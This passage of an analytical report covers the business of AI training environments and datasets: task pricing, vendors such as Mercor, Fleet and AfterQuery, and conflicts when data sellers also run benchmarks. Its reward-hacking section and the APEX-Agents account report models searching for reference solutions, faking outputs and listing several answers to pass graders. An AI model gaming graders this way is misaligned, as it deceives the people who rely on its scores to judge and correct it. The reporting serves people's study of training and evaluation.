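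Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Chance of a success in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27% | 47% |
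| 2% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 96% | 99.9% |

A lab that runs 64 attempts at a task with a 2% success rate will therefore learn nothing from it about a quarter of the time. Running 128 attempts reduces that to about 8%, but costs twice as much.

The table also shows why an impossible task is hard to recognise. If the model fails 128 times, the workbook may be missing its region column, or the task may just be difficult. Builders can settle this by asking a second person to do the task without seeing the solution. If that person succeeds, the lab can keep the task for later.

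Some buyers want a mix of tasks, including a few that the model never solves, some that it solves 5% of the time and some that it solves 30% of the time. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it becomes able to learn from the hardest ones. Once the success rate on a task reaches about 70%, the lab may drop it and use the computing power for a harder one. A builder therefore needs to know roughly what its customer's newest model can do, and even an excellent task is useful for only a limited time.

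### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task was meant to require. Suppose the spreadsheet grader checks only whether the revenue figures for the four regions are right. The model could add up the sales some other way and type four numbers into a blank sheet. The numbers would be correct, but there would be no pivot table, and the totals would be wrong as soon as somebody corrected a sale. Typing numbers is simpler than building a pivot table, so attempts that do it would succeed more often and training would reinforce that approach.

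A better grader would edit one of the sales, refresh the table and check that the right total changed. The model might still find a way to pass without doing the task, for example by opening the reference solution if the builder left it in the same container. Barber and Denain's interviewees had seen models search for the solution to a task and, in programming tasks, look at later versions of the code that already contained the fix. One founder said making a grader robust takes "many many iterations".

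Buyers consistently rank resistance to reward hacking as their top priority, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. This makes sense because an unsolvable task wastes money, but a task whose grader is easy to fool teaches the model to cheat while rising scores make the training look successful.

The grade is also nearly all that the model learns from. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that pre-training gives feedback on every token, or word fragment, whereas an RL attempt may run to thousands or even millions of tokens before the model receives a grade. If that grade is wrong, the model learns the wrong lesson from the whole attempt.

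Some builders grade the steps as well as the outcome. Plato, a San Francisco startup, pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations and checks whether the model followed the rules along the way, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026). Checking the steps would catch a model that typed in the totals instead of building a pivot table. But a grader that requires one sequence of clicks would also fail a model that built a good pivot table another way.

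### What labs pay

Barber and Denain's study is the fullest public source on prices. They spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine more, at environment companies, frontier labs and newer AI developers. Most of the prices are based on statements from a few of these people, and the price of a simple copy of a website comes from SemiAnalysis.

| What the lab buys | Price | Source |
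|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Contract with a builder | Often six to seven figures a quarter | Interviewees, including a founder |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders |

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that uses a browser. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

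As a lab buys more tasks, their total cost soon exceeds that of the software they run in. If it buys a simple copy for $20,000 and 300 tasks at $1,000 each, the software is 6% of the bill. If it buys a $300,000 copy of Slack instead, the software is half. Tasks that cost $20,000 each are mostly for complicated software engineering, and they are unusual even there.

Total spending on environments is large but well below spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Barber and Denain also give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

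### When does an exclusive sale pay?

A builder can sell an environment exclusively to one lab or sell it to several. Suppose the non-exclusive price is $100,000. At the multiples in the study, an exclusive sale would bring in $400,000 to $500,000. To earn more from non-exclusive sales, the builder would need at least five buyers at the low end of that range and six at the high end.

Kourabi and Patel found more than 35 companies selling environments at the start of 2026. Nearly all had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Even a builder that could approach six labs might prefer to sell exclusively to one. If each lab had a 60% chance of buying, the builder could expect 3.6 sales on average, which together are worth less than one exclusive contract, and it would have to negotiate six times instead of once.

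The lab pays the extra $300,000 to $400,000 to keep rivals from training on the same environment. This seems worthwhile when the environment simulates an unusual job and took months to design. It makes less sense for a copy of DoorDash, since a rival can buy another one elsewhere for about $20,000.

### What faulty tasks cost

If a lab buys 500 tasks at $1,000 each and 20% are broken, it wastes $100,000 on the 100 bad tasks. It also wastes the computing power it uses to train on them, which may cost more than the tasks did.

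Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, an essay for the environment builder Mechanize, estimate this computing at $2,400 a task. They assume that each attempt produces 500,000 tokens, that the lab makes 64 attempts and that a million tokens cost $15, the price xAI then charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. One training run then costs

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task.

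A lab uses a task in several experiments as well as in the final training run. If it uses each task five times, the total is $2,400 per task. For the 100 broken tasks, that comes to $240,000, which brings the lab's total loss to $340,000.

The estimate was a forecast for about a year ahead. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues put a typical attempt at 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 over all five uses. They also used the price customers pay for computing, arguing that a lab could sell the computing instead of training with it. If a lab's own cost is a third of that price, the loss in computing falls from $240,000 to $80,000.

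The amount wasted also depends on the kind of fault. A task that always fails shows up in the first run, and a lab that drops it then has wasted $480 of computing instead of $2,400. A task with a grader that accepts wrong answers appears to work, so the lab may go on using it in all five runs.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that labs should buy fewer, better tasks. With the figures above, 500 tasks cost $1.7 million in purchases and computing, or $4,250 for each of the 400 that work. If only 5% of another builder's tasks were faulty, the lab could pay about $1,640 for each task and still spend no more per working task. This conclusion is convenient for Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks, but the arithmetic supports it as long as tasks that cost more have fewer faults. A higher price isn't always necessary, because a task that a program took from GitHub and checked against real tests may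 cost very little and still work well.

Careful checking is also the hardest part of the business to expand. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality were hard. A lab researcher complained that many builders have an AI write a buggy copy of a website that is useless for training.

### Mechanize, Fleet, Deeptune and Prime Intellect

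Mechanize focuses on software engineering, and wants full-time experts to spend months on elaborate tasks instead of sending simple ones to contractors. It says it will simulate the parts of a job that are hard to grade, including coordinating with other people and changing priorities when something goes wrong. Erdil and colleagues expect that within a few years, tasks will include running a mock online shop or fixing a large computer system while it is under heavy load.

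Fleet copies business software such as Excel and Salesforce, which companies use to keep track of customers. Its early revenue came from custom work for large financial and insurance companies, according to Sacra, and then demand from labs grew rapidly. The Information reported in April 2026 that Fleet's annualised revenue had grown from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million, citing one person who knew about the company's fundraising talks. Fleet calculates that figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it had taken in about $15 million in three months. It was trying to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of about $750 million, up from less than $100 million in its first round.

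Deeptune calls its environments "training gyms". Its chief executive, Tim Lupo, compares existing models to pilots who have only read books and watched tutorials, and says Deeptune builds the flight simulators. *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune's $43M Series A* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that the New York company had about 20 employees and raised $43 million in March 2026. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that by July Deeptune had recreated hundreds of business applications and was selling environments to frontier labs and to Mercor.

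Mercor bought Deeptune that month for an undisclosed price. In *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Lazarus (2026) that he had invested in Deeptune's March funding round mainly because Mercor might buy the company. Mercor (2026) argued in its announcement that RL can now teach a model almost any task that someone can define and score, so the shortage is of places for models to practise.

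Prime Intellect gives environments away through its Environments Hub, a public open-source collection, and offers bounties to outsiders who build more. It earns money from other training products and services, such as computing power and software for running RL. In *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, Palazzolo groups it with companies that help developers run open-source models.

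Prime Intellect says it has more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). Those figures cover everything it sells, so they show little about the market for environments. The company raised $130 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $1 billion. Foody and Nic Ouporov of Fleet were among the investors, although both their companies sell what Prime Intellect offers free.

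Investors also backed several smaller builders in the second half of 2026. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July, partly from people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato raised its $16 million in October. In November, Alterra Labs, whose founder left medical school in his final year, raised $12.5 million for medical environments (Shao, 2026, *Alterra Labs announces $12.5 million seed round*).

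### Can these companies last?

A blogger who writes as andersonbcdefg thinks building an environment and selling it to a lab is a fine way for one person to make some money quickly, but a poor basis for most companies. The blogger argues that once a model has learned a skill, it can cheaply produce unlimited examples of it, so the environment that taught it loses nearly all its value. Environments that are easy to build already exist, and graduates who can't find programming jobs can use AI to write more. Paid environments also have to be better than the free ones from projects such as Prime Intellect's.

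The small number of buyers makes this worse. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They suspect it wants enough suppliers for some kinds of environment to become interchangeable and cheap. Anthropic also requires most of its suppliers to build in particular formats, which makes so many of them easier to manage and probably makes each one easier to replace. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but is building up its own data team. Google already owns Sheets and Docs, so it doesn't need to buy copies of them.

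A satisfied customer may not buy the same product again. OpenAI paid once for its copies of websites and can reuse them for later models, so a builder gets paid again only if it makes something new.

The large vendors can also sell environments together with the people who write tasks for them. Mercor's experts write tasks and rubrics, and Deeptune's engineers now build the software those tasks run in. Mercor had already bought Sepal AI, which Orrick's *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026) describes as a maker of training data, benchmarks and RL environments. In November 2026, Foody announced that Mercor had raised $750 million, partly to build more environments. Stanciuc reported that micro1 said in October it would spend $1 billion on company data, also to build environments. A lab that needs both a spreadsheet and 300 accountants to write tasks for it may prefer a single contract. The blogger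 similarly predicts that the only environment business likely to survive is the tedious one of recruiting and managing people, and that even this one won't last forever.

The best reply comes from Halluminate, a nine-person company in San Francisco that simulates financial work. In *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says that four of the top five American labs with closed models are paying customers, that the company is profitable and that its annualised revenue has passed the middle of the eight-figure range. If that means about $50 million, Halluminate brings in more than $5 million per employee. The revenue figure is based on work that customers have already paid for.

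Halluminate finds its next product by testing where models fail. In August 2026 it gave seven frontier models 88 tasks based on the checks that investors make before buying a company, and the best model scored 51% on average. One task asked for changes to a contract, using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms changed along the way, so the model had to work out which instructions were the latest. This task is far more complex than making a single pivot table, and a recent graduate with an AI coding tool would struggle to invent it without knowing how such deals work.

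Wu accepts that environments go out of date quickly. He estimates that his company's environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful for training frontier models, which would make them 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. If prices rise with complexity, those in Barber and Denain's study are already too low for the hardest work. The short life of these products is an advantage for a company that can keep up, because labs have to keep buying. A company of nine people may find it harder to keep up than Mercor does.

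Demand for environments also depends on how far skills carry over between them. If a model that had practised in one spreadsheet could handle any accounting program, labs would need few environments and the blogger would be right. Foody claims that skills carry over only to closely related tasks. The growth of Fleet and Halluminate fits that claim, as does Scale AI's statement in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments. But labs might also buy heavily while they find out whether the claim is true. Builders that copy popular websites are most at risk, because the copies are cheap to make and a model needs only limited practice at tasks such as ordering food.

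## What do companies that specialise in one field or one kind of data offer?

Some vendors specialise in one field, such as finance or programming, or in one kind of data, such as recorded speech. General vendors can also hire accountants, so a specialist needs to offer something harder to get. This might be reviewers who know a profession's conventions, a large group of competitive programmers, a collection of high-quality recordings, or permission to use hospital records.

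### Finance: AfterQuery

AfterQuery, a San Francisco company, started with *FinanceQA*, a test of financial analysis. Its founders, Mateega, Georgescu and Tang (2025), had people from hedge funds, private equity firms and investment banks write questions they would find useful at work.

One example from Mateega and colleagues is accounts payable days, the average time a company takes to pay its suppliers. Suppose a company owed suppliers $60 million at the start of the year and $100 million at the end, and its goods cost $400 million. The obvious calculation uses the year-end debt and gives 100/400 × 365, or 91 days. Mateega and colleagues follow the convention of averaging the two debts, which gives 80/400 × 365, or 73 days. A reviewer who didn't know the convention could approve the first answer, and training would then reward the mistake.

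Other questions can't be fully answered from the documents. For example, Costco publishes its variable lease costs but not the matching assets. An analyst would assume that variable leases have the same ratio of assets to costs as operating leases, and would state that assumption. A finance professional adds this kind of judgement. None of the four models tested in January 2025 answered even 5% of these questions correctly, though those models are long out of date.

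AfterQuery sells worked answers with the reasoning behind them, files showing how developers track down bugs, evaluation suites and simulated workstations, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI training data startup AfterQuery nabs $30M investment* (2026). Sacra's *AfterQuery* describes a customer-service model that used to invent order numbers and email addresses. After training on AfterQuery's data, it asked the customer for these details instead. AfterQuery says it works with nearly 100,000 professionals and sells to every leading AI lab. Its annualised revenue passed $100 million in early 2026, when the company was little more than a year old.

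### Code: Datacurve

Datacurve runs a website called Shipd, where software engineers compete for bounties. The company uses private tests to find which programming skills a lab's model lacks, then turns those gaps into paid challenges, Sacra reports. Serena Ge, a co-founder, told the University of Waterloo, "We treat this as a consumer product, not a data labelling operation." The approach suits programming because many engineers enjoy contests and software can check much of their work.

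By October 2025 Datacurve had paid more than $1 million in bounties. Maginative's *Datacurve Raises $15M Series A led by Chemistry* puts the number of contributors at over 14,000, so the average was about $70. Most of the money probably went to a small group of strong programmers.

Datacurve supplies labs with demonstrations, RL environments and logs of developers at work, which it records through its own code editor. It also supplies separate records of AI agents at work, which show how an agent checked its work and recovered from mistakes, details missing from the finished code. Datacurve writes some tasks from scratch. Its DeepSWE test had 113 of them across 91 code projects in August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Datacurve*. SWE-rebench took far more tasks, 21,336, from GitHub, but a model can't have seen the solution to a new task in a project's public history.

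### Speech: David AI

David AI, founded in 2024 by former Scale AI staff, pays people to have natural conversations and records each speaker on a separate channel. People interrupt each other and say "mm-hm" while someone else is talking. On an ordinary recording these sounds run together, which makes it hard to teach a model who said what.

David AI also records speech in finer detail than a telephone does. A digital recording can hold sound frequencies up to half the number of samples it takes per second. David AI takes at least 24,000 samples a second, enough for frequencies up to 12,000 hertz. Telephone recordings usually take 8,000 and lose everything above 4,000 hertz, which is why "s" and "f" are easy to confuse on the phone.

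David AI's main dataset has more than 15,000 hours of English conversation between two people, according to Sacra's *David AI*. By comparison, Switchboard, a classic research collection of telephone calls, has about 260 hours (VoxKitchen's *Switchboard-1 Release 2*). David AI also sells conversations in more than 15 languages, group discussions and talks between specialists in fields such as medicine. Customers can download a finished set within a day or two. David AI says its customers include most AI labs and most of the FAANG group (Meta, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google).

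### Health records and media: Protege

Protege, founded in New York in 2024, mainly licenses data that already exists. A lab can't lawfully collect hospital notes from the web, and negotiating with hospitals one by one would take a long time. Protege signs agreements with the data's owners, puts together a dataset for a particular use and pays the owners when a customer licenses their material.

By August 2025, Protege had over 100 data partners in health care and media. Chowdhry (2025), in *Protege*, describes a catalogue with more than 300,000 hours of video, half a million hours of sound recordings, hundreds of millions of medical images and billions of clinicians' notes. In a January 2026 press release (Business Wire, 2026), Protege said its customers included most of the "Magnificent Seven", the biggest American technology companies. A European broadcaster reportedly made over $1 million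 from its data in six months, according to BriefGlance's *Protege Scores $30M From a16z to Fuel AI's Real-World Data Engine*.

Protege supplies health records with identifying details removed. American health-privacy law generally lets a hospital share such records without asking the patients, so a lab can have a legal right to train on the notes of someone who never agreed to it and may never find out.

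### Filmed movement for robots

Little of the video on the web shows manual work from the worker's viewpoint. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a Chinese clothing factory that offered its workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to sew with cameras on their heads. In the United States, a staffing app better known for supplying line cooks pays people to film their chores (Komando, 2026).

Mifeng, a company that grew out of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, sells equipment, filming and data services together. Its collectors earn 20 yuan per usable hour, or up to 45 with daily bonuses, and pay 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment. A collector who filmed for eight hours at the basic rate, with half the footage usable, would earn 80 yuan. After rent, that leaves 41 to 61 yuan, or about 5 to 8 yuan per hour of filming. Footage collected without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, though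 the vendor also has to clean and label it.

Some customers are collecting footage themselves. The robot company Figure launched an app in August 2026 and reported 37.5 million uploaded clips by October. JD.com, the online retailer, plans to gather 10 million hours in two years from up to 600,000 people, or about 17 hours each if all of them take part. Outside suppliers still find buyers. Memories.ai, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, said three frontier labs were among its customers (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

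The footage seems to help. Nvidia trained its robot model GR00T 2 on more than 400,000 hours of it, and 易 reports that the model's progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. But video doesn't record how hard a hand presses or what it feels, and a robot's hand may not be able to copy a human one. Thousands of hours of footage of the same seam also add little, so variety probably matters more than JD.com's total suggests.

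Consent is a more serious problem here than with rubrics, whose writers know that they are training AI. Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons in a factory in southern India for $90 a month. She had been told to wear a camera three times before a reporter explained that the footage was meant to train robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she says in NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). Even workers who know the purpose may find it hard to refuse when their employer hands out the cameras.

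### Buying work that already exists

Vendors also buy files that people made for other reasons. In spring 2026 Mercor asked visual-effects artists for scenes from past productions, with camera, depth and motion data. Gizmodo's *AI Training Data Giant Mercor Is Reportedly Looking to Buy the Work*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, points out that much of this material probably belongs to the artists' employers. Mercor replied that it "does not buy intellectual property", although some of its messages used the words "looking to purchase".

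Katalysia's *Mercor Talent Marketplace Sample Job-Descriptions & Web-Screenshots* (2026) includes a Mercor listing for finance documents, copied in May. Mercor wanted Word files of investment memos, credit memos and audit reports, and refused anything written with AI help. It offered a one-time payment of $1, with a larger licence to follow if the sample was good enough. Applicants could submit only work they had created and had the right to share, and could not submit confidential files or anything owned by a current or former employer.

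This rule excludes most of what Mercor asked for. An investment memo written at a bank normally belongs to the bank, and a freelancer's memo is often confidential to the client. The applicant has to decide who owns each file, and Mercor would struggle to check the answer.

Ownership is usually clearer when a whole company sells its data. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, now also sells their code, documents, emails and Slack messages. The transcription company cielo24 sold 13 years of such records through SimpleClosure, according to the Forbes report quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 sales in about a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each, and recovered just over $1 million in total. The average was therefore little more than $10,000, so most sales must have been near the bottom of the range. heise online's *Lucrative internal data*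 reports that health and finance companies' records fetch the most.

A company generally owns what its staff write at work, so it may not need their permission to sell it. But few employees who complained about a manager in 2015 expected their words to be used to train an AI. SimpleClosure says it removes personal data, though colleagues might still recognise an unnamed person from the story. The files may also contain customers' secrets, which the failed company promised to keep.

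Buyers want these records because nobody wrote them to be graded. A lawyer who invents the café owner's lease will make sure that clause 31 settles the matter. A real file might contain a later letter that changes clause 14, an argument over whether the last rent payment arrived and three drafts of the same email. Mateega and colleagues make a similar criticism of finance tests, whose writers choose a document and then invent questions that it answers. Analysts have to start with the question and may find that the answer is missing.

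However, a real file comes without an instruction, a grader or marked mistakes, and an expert usually has to add these before a lab can train on it. Code needs less work because it often comes with tests. A lab can turn past repairs into tasks, as SWE-rebench did. According to Kourabi and Patel, it can also have a model plant new bugs and keep each one that makes at least one test fail. One private code base can therefore supply many tasks that no model has seen.

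### Higher prices, smaller markets

Specialists can charge more while they have few rivals. Sacra notes that David AI can charge premium prices because its formats are unusual. But specialists have few buyers. Much of AfterQuery's revenue comes from a few labs, so losing one or two would leave a large gap in its revenue.

Demand for a product can also end quickly. FinanceQA included conceptual questions, such as working out a profit margin from two price ratios. When Mateega and colleagues ran the test, GPT-4o answered 63% of these correctly and the newer o1 answered 86%, so a lab training o1 had little reason to buy more of them. o1 could still learn a lot from the harder questions about missing information. A specialist company has to keep finding tasks in its field that models can't yet do. David AI also faces the risk that artificial voices become good enough to replace some of its recordings.

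Rivals can also copy a recording format. Liva AI's *Yapdo Sample Data* describes more than 30,000 hours of conversation in 17 languages, also with separate channels. Protege added speech and motion capture to its original two fields in 2025, and it bought Calliope Networks for its premium video. Protege's contracts look harder to copy than a recording format, especially where an owner has granted it exclusive rights. Datacurve's position seems weaker, since its programmers can enter contests elsewhere.

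AfterQuery has moved furthest from its first field. Its launch notice, Y Combinator's *AfterQuery*, used finance as the main example but already offered sample datasets for programming and law. By April 2026 AfterQuery was also working in medicine and had published tests of coding and interface design. *They Applied to YC With Nothing*, an anonymous timeline, cites a Forbes report of a $3.2 billion valuation that September and says AfterQuery also sells to Chinese labs.

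When AfterQuery expanded beyond finance, its knowledge of subjects such as lease accounting was no help in testing coding agents, but it could reuse its method. It finds work that models do badly, publishes a test that exposes the weakness and sells data to fix it. Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox also publish tests. The expansion has made AfterQuery less dependent on finance, but it now competes directly with Mercor, which advertises more than 50 times as many experts.

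## Can a company that sells training data also test models fairly?

Many vendors both sell training data and test models, because the same experts can do both jobs. For example, lawyers who write lease reviews to train a model can also judge whether it has learned to review leases.

### Tests made to order

A lab that suspects its model is weak on leases might order 300 cases like the café owner's and never train on them. The lab can then test each new version of the model on questions that weren't in its training data and tell whether it has really improved.

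Before a launch, the lab may also want to compare its model with its rivals'. The vendor can do this by asking people which answer they prefer without telling them which model wrote each one. Testers often turn these choices into ratings on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 50 points means odds of 10^(50/400), or 1.33 to 1, so the leading model would win only 57% of comparisons.

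If the lab orders red teaming, the vendor reports how often its people provoke unsafe behaviour. They have to repeat each attack many times, because an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

Vendors also test the AI agents that other businesses want to use. Adarsh Hiremath of Mercor argues that a high score on a public benchmark doesn't show whether a model can handle one company's own systems, rules and unusual cases, as Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. Mercor therefore builds a separate benchmark for each business customer and bases any further training on the results.

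### Why publish a test for nothing?

A good benchmark is expensive to make, but it also advertises the vendor that made it. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* page has the question "Want to evaluate models or source training data?" under its ranking of models. Labs follow such rankings because a high place impresses their customers and investors. A vendor can also demonstrate the value of its data by training a model on it and publishing the rise in the model's benchmark score. Mercor (2026) says that this kind of training "validates the quality of our data".

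### APEX-Agents, the Remote Labor Index and Humanity's Last Exam

Mercor's best-known test covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how 256 experts from Mercor's network made it. Teams played partners, analysts and clients on a project for 5 to 10 days, and their emails, spreadsheets and slides became a simulated office. They made 33 of these offices, averaging 166 files each. The experts then wrote 480 tasks, which they estimated would take a professional 1.8 hours on average. In one short task, the model has to work out a company's price-earnings ratio by finding the share price in one file and the earnings in another.

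Each task has a rubric of about four criteria, and a model passes only if it meets all of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human experts in 98.5% of 747 cases. Gemini 3 Flash also ranked first, which looks suspicious, but it wrongly passed only one answer in a sample of 84 verdicts on its own work. Its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant.

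The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI made the Remote Labor Index from real jobs (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers, paying an average of $41 for each piece of past work. The projects include animations, architecture and data analysis, and had originally taken 29 hours and cost $633 on average. People compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The team first tried rubrics, which Scale sells, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards.

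The best scores on both tests have risen quickly:

| Date | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | – | 2.5% |
| January 2026 | 24.0% | – |
| February 2026 | 30% | 4% |
| July 2026 | – | 15.8% or 16.1% |
| September 2026 | 68.6% (revised test) | – |
| November 2026 | 84.2% (revised test) | – |

The February figures come from Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026). For July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, while Clark (2026) gives 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. The latest APEX-Agents score is for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

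Part of the rise in APEX-Agents scores comes from changes to the test. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen et al., 2026) reports that in July 2026 Mercor discovered models were raising their scores by giving several answers to tasks that had only one. The grader checked only whether the right answer was there. Suppose a task has three criteria, and for each the model has two equally likely figures, one of them correct. Giving one figure for each criterion yields a one in eight chance of passing, while listing both guarantees a pass.

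Mercor cut the test to 240 tasks, clarified the instructions in the simulated offices and introduced a grader that gives no credit for hedged answers. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the clearer tasks raised scores overall, so the February score of 30% and the September score of 68.6% aren't comparable.

Scale and the Center for AI Safety also organised *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), released in January 2025. Outside experts contributed its 2,500 academic questions. About three-quarters of them need a short, exact answer and the rest are multiple choice, so grading leaves less room for opinion. In November 2026 the best score in Mercor's own run, which left out 342 questions, was 57.9%.

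### How the interests conflict

A vendor can sell training tasks that closely resemble its own test. Mercor's catalogue of finished datasets includes one named after APEX-Agents and others named after public tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. In January 2026, soon after APEX-Agents came out, *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reported that training on 874 of Mercor's tasks had nearly doubled an open model's score of 3.8%. In September, Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reported that training on 1,928 tasks had raised a stronger model's score from 16.1% to 27.3%.

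None of the test's offices or instructions appeared in the training data, so the models hadn't seen the answers. Training on the data was like taking a preparation course from the exam board. A lab that buys the data could rank above an equally good rival that doesn't, and a reader of the ranking wouldn't know why. Some of the improvement does seem to be real skill, because the model trained in September also did better on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work made by other researchers.

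The vendor also benefits when models appear to lack a skill it can teach. While writing APEX-Agents, Mercor's experts tried their tasks on leading models and revised the tasks to make them harder. Suppose experts draft 1,000 realistic tasks and a model passes 60% of them. If they keep all 400 failures and only 100 of the passes, the model scores 20% on the finished test. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far Mercor's process made the APEX-Agents tasks unrepresentative of ordinary work. A test must be hard to be useful, but a low score on one built this way doesn't show that models fail at most of a banker's job.

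Mercor announced its accounting test on its *Model releases* page, writing, "No frontier model can reliably close the books." Mercor also sells a training dataset with the same name as the test.

Mercor also adds its own questions to public tests, and models usually do worse on them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95.4% on the public questions of BrowseComp, a web-search test, and 67.7% on Mercor's 100 extra ones. The model may have learned the public answers during training, or Mercor's questions may be harder. Mercor has also published a result where a model did better on its questions, which suggests it isn't only trying to make models look bad. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 61.0% on Mercor's questions and 52.0% on the public ones.

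A vendor also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the labs, because they are its customers, and it decides which scores to publish. When Mercor found models hedging their answers, it removed or withheld those models' scores and didn't name the models in its announcement. It had a good reason to leave the scores out, but outsiders can't check whether it treated every lab alike.

Different companies' models lead different Mercor tests. Mercor built an engineering test with Google, but in November 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led it with 48.3%, while Google's best model came fourth with 40.6%. On APEX-Agents, another Mercor test, Google's models held the first two places. Simple favouritism doesn't easily explain these results, though they don't rule out subtler effects.

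### Do the vendors' replies hold up?

Vendors can reply that both jobs need the same experts. At an AI Engineer conference, a Surge speaker named Heiner argued that a test of progress beyond today's models needs knowledge from outside those models, and that cheap workers may not recognise a worthwhile challenge. This is a good argument for having vendors write tests, but someone else can still grade the answers and publish the ranking. The Remote Labor Index partly separates these roles. Scale helped to design the test, but staff at the Center for AI Safety score the results, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

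Another reply is that a vendor can keep the questions secret. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, which makes it hard for a lab to train on them. But the vendor still knows the questions and can sell similar ones. Labs may also see the questions when their models are tested, because anyone testing a model through its developer's servers has to send the full text. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recommends hiding the questions but publishing how the test works and the evidence that it measures what it should. The paper compares Scale's private rankings with the face-recognition tests run by NIST, a US government institute that also hides its test data but has nothing to sell to the companies it ranks.

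Mercor isn't consistent about whether its test tasks are secret. Its page *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes the whole APEX-Agents dataset as open but later says the full set of tasks stays private. Anyone who accepts the conditions can download all 240 tasks of the revised test, with their rubrics and reference answers, from Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* page. The conditions forbid training on the tasks, but Mercor would struggle to prove that a lab had done so.

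Publishing everything lets outsiders rerun the test, which is the vendors' best reply to doubts about their fairness. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) describes a run of APEX-Agents with different software and settings from Mercor's, and warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Software can affect scores considerably. Mercor raised a small model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7%, without any training, by fixing faults in the software through which the model uses its tools. Whoever runs a test can therefore change a ranking without changing the questions.

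Vendors also check one another. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists tests by Scale, Datacurve and micro1 that Mercor runs itself, and a rival has good reason to report a mistake. The Remote Labor Index gets less of this scrutiny because outsiders have only ten of its projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, for example, takes its results from the index makers' own rankings.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

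Epoch AI doesn't sell training data, but it ran into similar trouble with FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for 300 of the problems and owned them. It also had access to the solutions, except for those in a planned set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying for them.

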